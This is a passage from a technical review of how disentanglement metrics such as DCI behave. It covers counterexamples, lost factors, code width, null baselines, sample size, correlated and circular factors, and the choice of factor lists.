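It is reasonable that a rotation doesn't affect E, because a network can undo one with its first layer. But E also hardly changed when the factors really did overlap. In another ten-variable code, each factor depended on five variables and shared some of them with other factors. Before rotation, D was 0.41 and E was 0.74. The paper concludes that E mainly measures how complex the function from code to factor is, rather than whether the factors are separate.

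The same tests suggest that 1 is not a realistic target for E, because E was 0.90 even when each factor was a copy of one variable. Values from different implementations or probe settings are therefore hard to compare.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

Eastwood and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how useful a code is. They measured the performance of 30 representations on 14 downstream tasks, which use the code as input. The correlation between E and performance was 0.96 with neural probes and 0.88 with random forests. With neural probes, D and C correlated with performance much more weakly.

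Some of this agreement is expected, because E summarises how well probes of limited capacity recover the factors, and the same codes will do better on a task that depends on those factors. The result is still useful for choosing a code for a neural network, because choosing by D would have worked much worse.

*Measuring Orthogonality* has broader evidence on D, from 2,160 VAEs of six types on six datasets. It tests how well three kinds of predictor recover the factors from each code, and correlates this with D across penalty strengths. These are the average correlations on four of the datasets:

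| Dataset | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.88 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| SmallNORB | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Cars3D | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.12 |

A forest splits on one variable at a time, so it benefits when each factor has its own variable. A network or a logistic regression can combine variables in its first step, so it benefits less. Eastwood and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern, except for forests on Cars3D and networks on SmallNORB. They did not include E in this comparison, so the evidence that E predicts performance still comes mainly from the original 30 representations.

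### The choice of capacity measure

One objection to explicitness is that capacity has no natural unit. Eastwood and colleagues measure it by the maximum depth of the trees for forests and by the logarithm of the number of extra parameters for networks. Other equally defensible measures would give different scores.

They answer, in effect, that ease of use always depends on the user. They define E relative to a class of probes and a measure of capacity, and they report it for more than one class. The mixed labels support this view, because their E is 1.00 with networks and 0.72 with forests, and both values are correct. Networks can use that code easily, while forests have more difficulty. An evaluator who knows which kind of predictor will use the code can measure E with that class.

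This handles the choice of class better than the choice of unit. In the example with codes A and B, capacities of 6 and 12 on the logarithmic scale correspond to about 400 and 163,000 extra parameters. If the horizontal axis shows the number of extra parameters instead of its logarithm, E_j rises from 0.69 to 0.80 for code A and from 0.64 to 0.98 for code B. Code B is now more explicit than code A, although neither the codes nor the probes have changed. Nearly all of the new axis lies between the medium and large probes, where code B has the lower loss.

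The ranking can flip because the two curves cross. If one code has a lower loss than another at every capacity until both reach the same minimum at the same probe, it has the higher E_j under any unit that ranks the probes in the same order. Researchers who report E should therefore also show the loss-capacity curves, so readers can check whether a difference in E depends on the unit.

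## High scores for bad representations and low scores for good ones

On a complete grid of factor values, correlations in the data cannot distort the scores. Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) can still be low for a good code or high for a poor one because of the formulas, the width of the code or the size of the sample.

### Two counterexamples to D

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke argue that D should be high whenever each code variable follows one factor, and low otherwise. They construct one importance matrix for each requirement to show that D can fail it.

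The first has 11 factors and 11 code variables. Each variable has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Its entropy is

H_11 = −0.8 log_11 0.8 − 10 × 0.02 log_11 0.02 = 0.0744 + 0.3263 = 0.4007,

so D is 0.60. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider this too low, because every variable clearly stands for one factor and hardly reflects the rest.

Most of the entropy comes from the ten tiny entries. If the same 20% were all on one other factor, D would be 0.79, so D is higher for one large impurity than for ten slight ones. A score based on the gap between the two largest shares reverses this ranking, with 0.78 for the ten slight impurities and 0.60 for the single large one. Either ranking is defensible. A 20% share of hue may mislead someone who wants to read size from c_3 more than traces of ten factors would, but someone who wants to explain every change in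 c_3 has to consider eleven factors when the impurities are slight and only two when there is a single large one.

Reporting informativeness (I) doesn't resolve this, because the probes could be accurate or inaccurate with the same matrix. The 11 individual scores and C don't help either, since they are all 0.60. The evaluator has to look at the matrix, or at least at the largest share in each row, and then check whether the small entries are real, since trees that are too deep spread importance over irrelevant variables. One way to check is to compute permutation importance on the test images. Shuffling a variable that the probe used only to fit noise will barely change the probe's error on average. If the ten small entries vanish under this measure, D is 1, and the probe caused the score of 0.60.

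The second counterexample has two factors, here called hue and scale, and two code variables:

| | Hue | Scale | Weight ρ_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 1 | 0 | 0.909 | 1.00 |
| c_2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.53 |

D = 0.909 × 1 + 0.091 × 0.531 = 0.957.

C is also high, with a plain mean of 0.96. But if the entries are the weights of linear probes on standardised, uncorrelated variables, the code has practically lost the scale, because the probe for it explains only about 0.09², or 0.8%, of the variance in scale.

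In this case, the other scores help reveal the problem. The probe for scale has a relative error of 0.996, barely better than guessing the mean, which would give an error of 1. The average error over both factors is less useful because it is about 0.5, which could equally come from two half-captured factors. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend measuring each factor separately for this reason. The individual D_2 of 0.53 is also a warning sign.

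Dividing each column by its total does not fix the problem. D stays at 0.96, and D_2, whose low value had served as a warning, rises to 0.92. This happens because the entries of c_2 become 0.01 and 1, which makes it look like an almost pure variable for scale.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose a different score, 3CharM, to address this. It assigns each code variable to the factor with which the variable shares the most information, then subtracts the information the variable shares with the second-highest factor. Each factor gets the largest of these gaps among its assigned variables, or 0 if it has none. The score is the sum of the factors' gaps divided by the total entropy of the factors. If the entries above are treated as mutual information and each factor has an entropy of 1, the second counterexample scores (1 + 0.08)/2 = 0.54 and the first scores 0.78. Both values fit intuition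 better than those of D.

The disadvantage of 3CharM is that a score of 0.54 could mean either that the code has lost a factor or that it has mixed two. Carbonneau and colleagues, who call the score DCIMIG, found that it was also a perfect 1.0 for codes that stored every factor two or four times. Reporting D with a separate error for each factor takes more space but shows what is wrong.

### Lost factors

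A code can also lose a factor completely. Suppose that a code for dSprites has four variables, which match the shape, the scale and the two positions exactly, and contains nothing about orientation. The first four columns of R then have a single 1 each. The column for orientation depends on the probe, and the scores depend on that column:

| Importances for orientation | Code variables | D | C, plain mean | C, weighted mean |
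|---|---|---|---|---|
| near zero, spread evenly | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| add up to 1, spread evenly | 4 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| add up to 1, all on one live variable | 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| add up to 1, spread evenly | 10, six dead | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| add up to 1, all on one dead variable | 10, six dead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

D is 0.69 when each of the four variables has an importance of 1 for its own factor and 0.25 for orientation. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2, and their entropy to base 5 is 0.31, so D is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If the code has six dead variables, they take up more than half of the importance for orientation. They seem to matter only for orientation, so they look perfectly disentangled, and D rises to 0.83.

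Raw lasso weights tend to produce the first row of the table, and tree importances that add up to 1 tend to produce the evenly spread rows. If lasso removes all the weights for orientation, C_j is zero divided by zero, and the overall C depends on how the software handles this. Leaving the factor out gives a C of 1, while adding a tiny constant to every entry makes the column even and gives an unweighted mean of 0.80.

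Neither convention is enough by itself. A D of 1 is correct for the four variables, which don't mix factors, but it hides the loss of the fifth factor. A D of 0.69 shows that something is wrong, but a reader could mistake the problem for mixing. The best remedy is to check the test errors first, then compute D and C over only the factors that the probes predict clearly better than guessing, and report how many were left out. Here the result would be "four of five factors recovered, D = C = 1 on those four".

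Computing C as a weighted mean makes the loss of a factor harder to notice. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for analysing representations of several types of data at once, weights each factor by its total informativeness and describes this as the standard method, although the 2018 paper used the plain mean. With raw importances, weighting by informativeness gives a lost factor almost no weight, so C cannot show that it is missing.

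Other scores have the same weakness. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) identifies it in MIG-sup, which applies the gap from MIG to code variables instead of factors. MIG-sup divides the mutual information by an entropy, so a code can lose information without scoring lower.

### What happened to lost factors in the Joshi study

Joshi and colleagues included lost factors in a large set of controlled tests. They drew random values for 2 to 20 factors, calculated codes of 1 to 200 variables from them with fixed formulas rather than trained models, and scored the codes on 50 to 10,000 samples. The nine kinds of code were rescaled copies of the factors, curved copies, linear mixtures, codes with lost factors, four kinds of overcomplete code (more variables than factors) and random noise. The tests also covered different dependencies between factors,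 but the results here are for independent factors.

The formula for each code is known, so we know whether the code should score high or low. However, all the factors were continuous, unlike those in dSprites, and the flaws in a trained network's code may not resemble those the formulas produce.

The February 2026 version of the study contradicts itself on lost factors. It includes a proof that D and C both approach 1 when a code drops some factors and keeps the others perfectly. The perfect D mentioned earlier, for a code that keeps one factor out of ten, follows from this proof. But according to the figure caption for the ten-factor experiment, D declines steadily as factors are removed.

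The table above suggests an explanation. The proof assumes that the importances for a dropped factor are close to zero, as in the first row. A steady decline is what one would expect if each column adds up to 1. If a code has m variables, each of which matches one of the K factors, and the importances for the lost factors are spread evenly, then

D = (m/K) log_K m.

With ten factors, this gives 0.86 when the code keeps nine, 0.35 when it keeps five and 0 when it keeps only one. The study also describes the probe for D as nonlinear in some places and as lasso in another, which would fit the two different results.

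The version published in August 2026 comes with a suite of evaluation software. Users can quickly check how this or any other implementation treats lost factors by taking five independent factors, using four of them as the code and computing D. A result near 1 means the software uses raw importances, and a result near 0.69 means it normalises the columns and spreads the lost factor evenly.

### Changing the number of factors or variables

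The effect of a code's width on C, described earlier, is modest for the short codes of VAEs but large for modern networks:

| Code variables (L) | C if two variables share a factor equally | Variables per factor when C = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 0.92 | 64 |

The right-hand column is the square root of L. A C of 0.50 therefore means that a reader needs two variables to recover a factor from the smallest code, which has 4 variables, and 64 to recover it from the largest, which has 4,096, the width of some language models' internal representations. A C of 0.92 for such a model and 0.70 for a ten-variable VAE may reflect exactly the same two-way split.

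The number of factors, K, has a smaller effect on D, because datasets differ less in K. But K can also change by accident on a single dataset. If an evaluator leaves in the constant colour factor of dSprites, the logarithm has base 6 instead of 5, and a variable that two factors share equally scores 0.61 instead of 0.57, the same as on 3D Shapes. The mistake affects informativeness more, because every probe predicts a constant perfectly, which raises the average accuracy of random guessing from 0.12 to 0.26. A perfect code may also lose a sixth of its completeness if the software treats the empty column for colour as evenly spread. Removing constant factors before scoring prevents these errors.

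To compare scores across datasets or code widths, the evaluator can convert D and C into the counts described earlier. Both splits in the example about C then give a count of 2. This conversion corrects only for the base of the logarithm, not for any change in the probe's behavior that a wider code may cause.

Eastwood and colleagues found that informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) changed with the width of the code when they trained ordinary autoencoders on the photographs in MPI3D. I rose from 0.75 with 5 variables to 0.99 with 10, which is unsurprising because MPI3D has seven factors. E barely changed over this range, but it rose from 0.72 with 10 variables to 0.90 with 100 and 0.93 with 500. They attribute this rise to the larger number of parameters in the linear probe. Researchers should therefore compare a wide code with another of the same width before attributing its high E to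 its training method.

### Linear mixtures of the same width as the factors

D is close to 0 when a code has as many variables as factors and each variable blends all the factors. Some researchers think this is too harsh. Carbonneau and colleagues imagine rotating a perfectly disentangled code. The factors still vary independently along fixed directions in the rotated code, but D and C are low because those directions no longer line up with the code variables. They think a good score should recognise such a code.

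Whether a low D for a rotated code is a false negative depends on what the code is for. The low score is correct for someone who wants to read individual variables, since they can't use a rotated code, but the rotation doesn't matter to someone who can look along any direction. In the second case, the evaluator can use the training labels to find the rotation that best aligns the variables with the factors, then report D on the test images before and after applying it. A large increase means that the code separates the factors along directions other than its axes. The value after rotation shouldn't replace the original, because finding the rotation requires labels.

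Joshi and colleagues make a stronger complaint, that D falls to nearly 0 even for moderate mixing. They mixed the factors by rotating them at random, stretching the result by different amounts in different directions, and rotating it again. They measured the degree of mixing by κ, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, and found that D was near 0 for every κ above 1.

But κ is a poor measure of mixing. For example, a code whose two variables are the sum and difference of hue and scale rotates the factors and stretches them equally, so κ is 1, even though each variable is an equal blend of both factors. With random rotations on either side of the stretching, a code can be thoroughly mixed at any κ, and its low D is then correct. When Carbonneau and colleagues mixed the factors gradually, most scores of this type, including DCI, also fell gradually.

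D can nevertheless be low when the factors are only slightly mixed. If a rotation of 10 degrees mixes two factors, each variable still has a correlation of 0.98 with its own factor. The absolute weights of a linear probe are 0.98 and 0.17, so the shares are 0.85 and 0.15, and D is only 0.39. If the importances are instead the share of variance that each variable explains, the weights are squared, the shares become 0.97 and 0.03, and D is 0.80. An evaluator who gets a low D from lasso should therefore check the correlations between the variables and the factors, or recompute D from explained variance, before concluding that the code is badly mixed.

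### Linear mixtures in overcomplete codes

A wide linear mixture, by contrast, can score too high. Joshi and colleagues mixed five independent factors into codes of increasing width. D was about 0.42 when the code had 1.5 times as many variables as factors, and about 0.80 when it had ten times as many. Judged by these scores, the average variable appeared to matter for 2.5 factors in the narrow code and 1.4 in the wide one, although both codes were dense mixtures.

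The likely reason is that a probe has more variables to draw on. In eight random mixtures of five independent factors, the one closest to hue typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it. With 50 mixtures, that correlation rises to about 0.90. A probe that relies on a few good predictors will concentrate on these variables, and the weights ρ_i will give most of the others little influence on D. The high score is partly accurate, since the wide code does contain some nearly pure variables, but a variable picked at random from the 50 will usually be a blend of factors.

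D was more reliable on the other overcomplete codes in the study. It stayed near 1 for codes that held several rescaled copies of each factor and for codes that spread each factor over its own group of variables, such as a sine and a cosine. With 20 factors, twice as many variables and 1,600 samples, D still clearly distinguished the mixed code from the others. D is therefore most likely to mislead when a very wide code has a fairly high D and nobody knows what a mixed code of that width would score.

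Joshi and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing the code with controls of matched dimension. One easy control is to rotate the code at random and score it again with the same probe, samples and settings. If a 50-variable code for five factors has a D of 0.82 before the rotation and 0.80 after, its variables separate the factors barely better than random directions do. For a code of this size, the useful range of D would be about 0.80 to 1. This baseline depends on the probe, so evaluators need to measure it themselves.

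Another option is to compute the importances from one code variable at a time, so that a variable's row of the matrix doesn't depend on which other variables are available. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) does this for InfoM, the part of InfoMEC that is closest to D. It criticises the tree-based version of DCI for considering all the variables jointly, which is slow and makes the result depend heavily on settings such as tree depth. According to the paper, both problems get worse as the number of code variables grows.

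Scoring variables one at a time can be unfair to a good code, however. Sepliarskaia and colleagues have an example with two factors and three variables, in which c_1 reflects only the first factor, c_3 reflects only the second, and c_2 reflects both. If c_1 and c_3 each carry an amount ε of information about their factor and c_2 carries ε_1 about each, then

D = ε / (ε + ε_1).

With full information everywhere, D is 0.50, even though one could ignore c_2 and read both factors from clean variables. A joint probe might well do this and give a D near 1. If ε and ε_1 are both tiny but ε_1 is much smaller, D is close to 1 for a code that contains almost no information. It therefore makes sense to report D from both a joint probe and single variables for wide codes. A high D from the joint probe and a low D from single variables suggest that the code has some clean variables among many mixed ones.

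### Codes that contain no information

A null encoder produces random codes unrelated to the images, so any score clearly above zero is a false positive. Joshi and colleagues used uniform random numbers, and normally distributed ones gave nearly the same results. The ratio of code variables to samples, L/n, mattered most. D was close to 0 when samples were plentiful and moderately inflated when they were scarce, especially for codes with not many more variables than there were factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was much more inflated, reaching 0.83 when there were half as many variables as samples. The share of variance that the probes explained on held-out data stayed near 0 throughout.

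They attribute the inflation of D to the few accidental weights that survive lasso's penalty, as in the pure-noise test by Carbonneau and colleagues.

Joshi and colleagues expect the inflation to disappear as the sample grows, but for D it may not. The pure-noise test used 20,000 samples for eight variables, so L/n was only 0.0004, yet lasso's scores were still above 0.3. Accidental weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but D divides each weight by its row total, which cancels out the shrinkage. For eight factors, an unpenalized linear probe has an expected D of about 0.12 on noise, whether n is 2,000 or 2 million. Lasso can raise this by removing the smaller weights.

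A well-tuned penalty would remove every weight, leaving D undefined, and software should report it as undefined. Random forests avoided the problem in the same test, probably because irrelevant variables are equally useful for fitting noise, so they receive similar importances.

The remedy is to run a null encoder through the whole procedure, with the same L, K, n, probe and tuning, and report its scores beside the real ones. Shuffling the rows of the code table, so that each image gets another image's code, is better than generating random numbers because it keeps the dead variables and the correlations between variables, and breaks only the codes' link to the factors. Repeating the shuffle 20 times shows how much the baseline varies.

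Held-out informativeness is a simpler check. If the probes predict no better than guessing, D and C describe noise and should be ignored. If they predict only slightly better, a null encoder is still useful because it shows how much of D could come from chance.

### How many samples are enough

In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with five factors, D needed about 500 samples to stabilize. Below 200 samples, its confidence intervals were wide, particularly for curved or mixed codes. A mixed code of ten variables was less stable than one of five because there were twice as many importances to estimate from the same data. InfoM and MIG also have this problem, and the software could not compute them with 50 samples.

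These figures are for short codes, and 500 samples would be far too few for long ones. Joshi and colleagues warn that MCC becomes unreliable when L/n exceeds 0.1, and advise keeping L much smaller than n for every score. With 500 samples, a code of 64 variables has a ratio of 0.13, which is already over this limit. A 4,096-variable code would need about 41,000 samples to reach 0.1. The raw pixels of a 64 by 64 colour image, for which forests gave the implausible D of 0.84, would need about 123,000, far more than the 17,568 images in Cars3D. The standard procedure of Locatello and colleagues uses 10,000 training points for ten variables, a ratio of 0.001.

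A ratio of 0.1 is a warning level for MCC, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable D, which needed more samples than MCC to settle. The required number also depends on the probe and on how many values each factor takes. A safer approach is to compute D on a quarter, half and all of the sample, with several random draws each time. If the average D still changes between half the sample and the full sample, the sample is too small. If more labelled images are unavailable, the evaluator can shorten the code with PCA, but PCA produces new variables that mix the old ones, so the resulting D describes the shortened code and gives little information about the original variables. Choosing a subset of the original variables avoids this problem, but the evaluator needs to select them on separate data. Otherwise the selection favours variables that match a factor by chance, and the null encoder must go through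 the same selection to measure this effect.

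## When the listed factors are correlated, circular or unrecoverable

The scores compare a code with a list of factors, so the list can cause a low score. Two factors may be correlated, an angle may need more than one code variable, or the images may not fully show a factor. In these cases, even the best code a model could learn may score below 1.

### Correlated factors

Bananas are mostly yellow, so a code variable for shape also helps to predict colour. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that this happens even when the code is perfectly disentangled. Any importance that the probe for colour gives to the shape variable lowers the disentanglement score (D).

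Whether a probe uses the wrong variable depends partly on how accurately the right one encodes the factor. Suppose hue and scale have a correlation of 0.8, and c_1 and c_2 are exact copies of them. A linear probe can predict hue perfectly from c_1 alone, so c_2 adds nothing, and D is 1. If both variables also contain independent noise with a quarter of the variance of the factors, c_2 provides extra information about hue. The best linear prediction of hue is then 0.66 c_1 + 0.22 c_2, the prediction of scale has the same weights swapped, and D falls to 0.19. If hue and scale were uncorrelated, the same noise would leave D at 1.

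A random forest may use the wrong variable even without noise, because many forests consider only a random subset of the variables at each split. When c_1 isn't in the subset, a correlated c_2 is the best substitute.

Researchers disagree about how a score should respond to correlation. Almudévar and Ortega built codes of four variables from four factors and varied the dependence between the factors from none to complete. D and completeness (C) hardly changed, which they count as a fault. They argue that a variable that mixes shape with colour should score higher when the two are strongly dependent, because it still mostly describes the shape. Joshi and colleagues instead require that a fixed encoder's score not depend on the correlation. Their requirement makes more sense for someone who wants to know what a model has learned, since the correlation is a property of the data. Almudévar and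 Ortega's view is reasonable if the code will only be used on data with the same correlations.

By Joshi and colleagues' standard, D does better than the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For example, if c_1 is hue plus half of scale and c_2 is scale plus half of hue, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. The linear probes that undo the mixture have the same weights in both cases, so D stays at 0.08. In the 2026 tests, D also distinguished rescaled copies of correlated factors from mixtures better than MCC did, though it was somewhat sensitive to the sign of the correlation when there were few factors.

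However, these tests provide little evidence about slightly mixed codes, because D was already close to 0 for every condition number κ above 1 and correlation could hardly lower it further. The paper treats κ = 1 as no mixing, but rotated codes also have a κ of 1.

### Models trained on correlated data

Correlation in the training images can also change the code itself. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They made five training sets from dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, each with one correlated pair of factors. In one version of 3D Shapes, for example, larger objects tended to have larger orientation angles. The parameter σ set how far the pair could deviate from a linear relationship, and the strongest correlation used σ = 0.2. For each training set and correlation strength, they trained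 180 models of the same six types that Locatello and colleagues studied.

They measured how entangled each pair of factors was with a score based on the importance matrix. Imagine a link between a factor and a code variable wherever the importance exceeds some threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which a chain of links still connects the two factors. These are the averages:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
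|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two datasets. When size and orientation were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, one code variable typically followed the direction in which both increased together, and another followed the perpendicular direction.

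Träuble and colleagues also proved that the training objective favours entangled codes. A VAE's prior treats the code variables as independent. If c_1 were the size and c_2 the orientation, the model would generate large objects at small angles as often as at large ones, unlike the training data, in which size and orientation are correlated. A model with an entangled code can match the data exactly. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that a disentangled code is one of many that fit the images equally well when the factors are independent, but with correlated factors it fits worse than the best entangled codes.

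Träuble and colleagues computed the usual scores over all the factors, and none revealed this entanglement. The scores showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, on either correlated or uncorrelated test data. When they scored only the two correlated factors, D tracked the entanglement, while the other scores showed weak trends or none.

The average can hide the problem. Suppose a code for 3D Shapes has six equally important variables, of which four each encode a single factor and the other two each depend equally on size and orientation. D is then 0.87 over all six factors but 0 over size and orientation alone. Differences between seeds could easily obscure the drop from 1 to 0.87, so an evaluator who knows that two factors were correlated during training should also compute D for that pair.

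Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement using a few labels. They found the two entangled variables, trained a linear regression to predict size and orientation from them, and replaced them with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, this reduced the average entanglement score for the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked better and often gave a perfect D. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) instead requires only that every combination of code values be possible, not that the variables be independent. It uses D as its main measure of success.

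The best remedy for the evaluation is to score the code on data without the correlation, such as the complete grid, even if the model was trained on correlated images. With real photographs, an evaluator can sample each combination of factor values equally often. If some combinations never occur, the evaluator can't do this, but can still check whether the shape variable predicts colour among the bananas alone, which would show that the variable holds more than shape.

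Almudévar and Ortega base their definition of disentanglement on the same idea. They propose two scores: minimality, the share of a variable's information that concerns its best-matching factor, and sufficiency, the share of a factor's information that its best variable holds. They tested these on 108 trained encoders. As the factors became more dependent on each other, sufficiency still tracked well how accurately a forest could predict each factor from a single variable, while the other scores tracked it much less well. This is partly because sufficiency measures nearly the same thing as the task.

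### One factor as a function of another

In an extreme case, one factor determines another exactly. Joshi and colleagues set z_2 = z_1³ and scored a code that contained a rescaled copy of every factor. D was below 1, even with larger samples.

A tree uses only the order of a variable's values, and cubing numbers doesn't change their order. Any split of the training images on c_1 is therefore also available on c_2, so the images give no basis for choosing the right variable. If the probes for z_1 and z_2 divide their importance between the two variables in the same way, each variable they use appears equally important for both factors. D is then 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that the drop shrinks as the number of factors grows but doesn't vanish.

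A linear probe, by contrast, can still give this code a D of 1. Since c_2 is a multiple of z_2, the probe can predict z_2 exactly from c_2 alone, and any weight on c_1 would add an error that no weight on c_2 could cancel. The paper instead attributes this result to z_1 and z_1³ being uncorrelated when z_1 is normally distributed, but their correlation is 0.77.

The list contains the same information twice, so the lower score doesn't indicate a fault in the code. The evaluator should remove one of the two factors before computing D.

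### Angles and hues

A code that stores a full circle of angles in one variable must jump at some angle, so that two nearly identical images get very different codes. Storing the sine and cosine avoids the jump but takes two variables, which lowers completeness. Hue has the same problem because hues also form a circle.

Eastwood and Williams anticipated this. They point out that models whose code variables follow a distribution on a line, such as the standard normal, cannot accurately represent a circular factor with one variable. In their teapot experiment, the azimuth covered the full circle, while elevation and the three colour amounts did not. These were the completeness scores:

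| Code | Azimuth, lasso | Azimuth, forest | Mean of other factors, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| VAE | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| β-VAE | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| InfoGAN | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

With random forests, the azimuth has the lowest completeness of the five factors for every model. In a code of ten variables, a perfect sine and cosine pair would score 0.70, so InfoGAN's 0.59 is fairly good. The β-VAE's 0.28 corresponds to about five variables, more than the azimuth being circular would account for.

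Encoding an angle as its sine and cosine need not lower disentanglement (D). When Carbonneau and colleagues tested this encoding, random forests gave a D of 1.0 and a completeness (C) of 0.7. Lasso gave a D of only 0.8, even though no variable mixed two angles.

Some researchers therefore reject completeness as a requirement. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) argues that the definition of disentanglement should not include completeness, because forcing a factor into one variable can make the code less useful. It gives the example of an object's orientation, represented by its sine and cosine. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports disagreement on this point, with most recent methods at the time assuming one variable per factor and many others allowing several.

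Completeness still measures something real here, since a reader needs both variables to recover the angle, but a score of 1 is the wrong target. In 3D Shapes, three of the six factors are hues. If a ten-variable code stores each hue as a perfect pair of variables and each other factor in a single variable, its completeness is 0.85.

It is safer to list the angle as one factor than to list its sine and cosine separately. Its C_j can then be compared with 1 − log_L 2, the score of a perfect pair in a code of L variables. Listing the sine and cosine separately would make D depend on the angle's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the model measured the angle from a point 45 degrees further round, each of the two variables encoding it would be an equal blend of the listed sine and cosine, and D for that pair would be 0.

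### Orientation in dSprites

No code can contain information that the images lack. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) notes that, because of these symmetries, the dataset's factors and images do not correspond one to one. The plots of predicted against true rotation in *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) show each shape's symmetry.

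This limits how well any probe can predict the orientation. An image of a square shows the angle within a quarter turn but not which of the four quarters it belongs to. The variance of a uniform variable is proportional to the square of its range, so the visible part accounts for (1/4)², or 1/16, of the variance in orientation. For the ellipse, the figure is (1/2)², or 1/4. If the symmetry is exact and the 40 orientations are evenly spaced around the circle, the best possible results are:

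| Shape | Share of variance explained | Error relative to guessing the mean | Accuracy of a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.06 | 0.97 | 25% |
| Ellipse | 0.25 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Heart | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| All three together | 0.44 | 0.75 | 58% |

If informativeness is the average accuracy over the five factors, a perfect code can then reach only 0.92.

These limits are not quite exact in the dataset. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) gives the orientations as 40 evenly spaced values from 0 to 2π. If both ends are included, the step is 9.2 degrees and a quarter turn is 9.75 steps, so a quarter turn leaves a square a quarter of a step, or 2.3 degrees, from the nearest listed orientation. A very precise network could in principle use these small differences to tell which quarter of the full turn the orientation is in. A VAE with blurry reconstructions is unlikely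 to do so, which may be one reason none of the models that Galperin and Köthe tested on dSprites isolated orientation.

The symmetries can also lower D. Suppose one code variable stores the visible angle, from 0 to 90 degrees for squares and from 0 to 360 for hearts. A visible angle of 40 degrees corresponds to an orientation of 40 for a heart, but to 40, 130, 220 or 310 for a square. The best regressor for orientation therefore also uses the shape variable, which then appears to matter for two factors.

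*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gives orientations that look alike the same label, so a square has one label for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This makes orientation recoverable but dependent on shape, since the heart has more distinct labels than the square. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation* instead keeps only the orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images and keeps shape and orientation independent. This is better for DCI, although a square near 90 degrees still looks almost the same as one at 0.

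Removing the symmetry doesn't make the rest of the task easy. *DSReg* (2026) also restricts the orientation to a quarter turn, but a linear probe on its encoder's code still explained only about 53% of the variance in the factors.

### More than one correct description

Even when the factors are independent and recoverable, someone has to choose them. Eastwood and Williams described the colour of their teapots by the amounts of red, green and blue. A person might prefer hue, saturation and brightness, which contain the same information. A code with one variable each for hue, saturation and brightness would have a low disentanglement score (D) when measured against red, green and blue, because changing the hue changes several of those amounts.

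The choice of listed factors can change D completely. A rectangle can be described by its length and width, or equally well by its area and its ratio of length to width. The log of the area is the sum of log length and log width, and the log of the ratio is their difference. If log length and log width are independent and vary equally, a code that stores log area and log ratio has a D of 0 when the evaluator lists log length and log width as the factors, but a D of 1 when the evaluator lists log area and log ratio.

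Joshi and colleagues give an example from physics with four measurable quantities: the temperature of a resistor, its resistance, the current and the voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that holds only temperature and current therefore loses no information. Its D is 1 if those two are the listed factors, but 0.35 if all four are listed and the voltage probe uses both code variables equally.

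Sometimes the data favour one description. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) applies two classical results to codes that are linear mixtures of the factors. Independent component analysis can recover independent factors if at most one of them is normally distributed. PCA can recover uncorrelated factors, even normal ones, if their variances all differ and the mixture keeps them at right angles. In the rectangle example, if log length and log width are independent and uniform, then log area and log proportions are dependent, so a search for independent variables favours length and width.

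This clue disappears when the factors are independent and normal with equal variance, because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the factors also enter the data only through a linear mixture, the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. This is the rotation problem in factor analysis. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that D and C are not valid here, because they depend on an arbitrary rotation, while informativeness remains valid. For two factors and a linear probe, D is 1 if the model finds the original axes, 0 if it is 45 degrees off, and about 0.2 on average over all angles. Eastwood and Williams chose not to use the labels to rotate the code back, because they wanted to evaluate models that have no access to the factors at test time.

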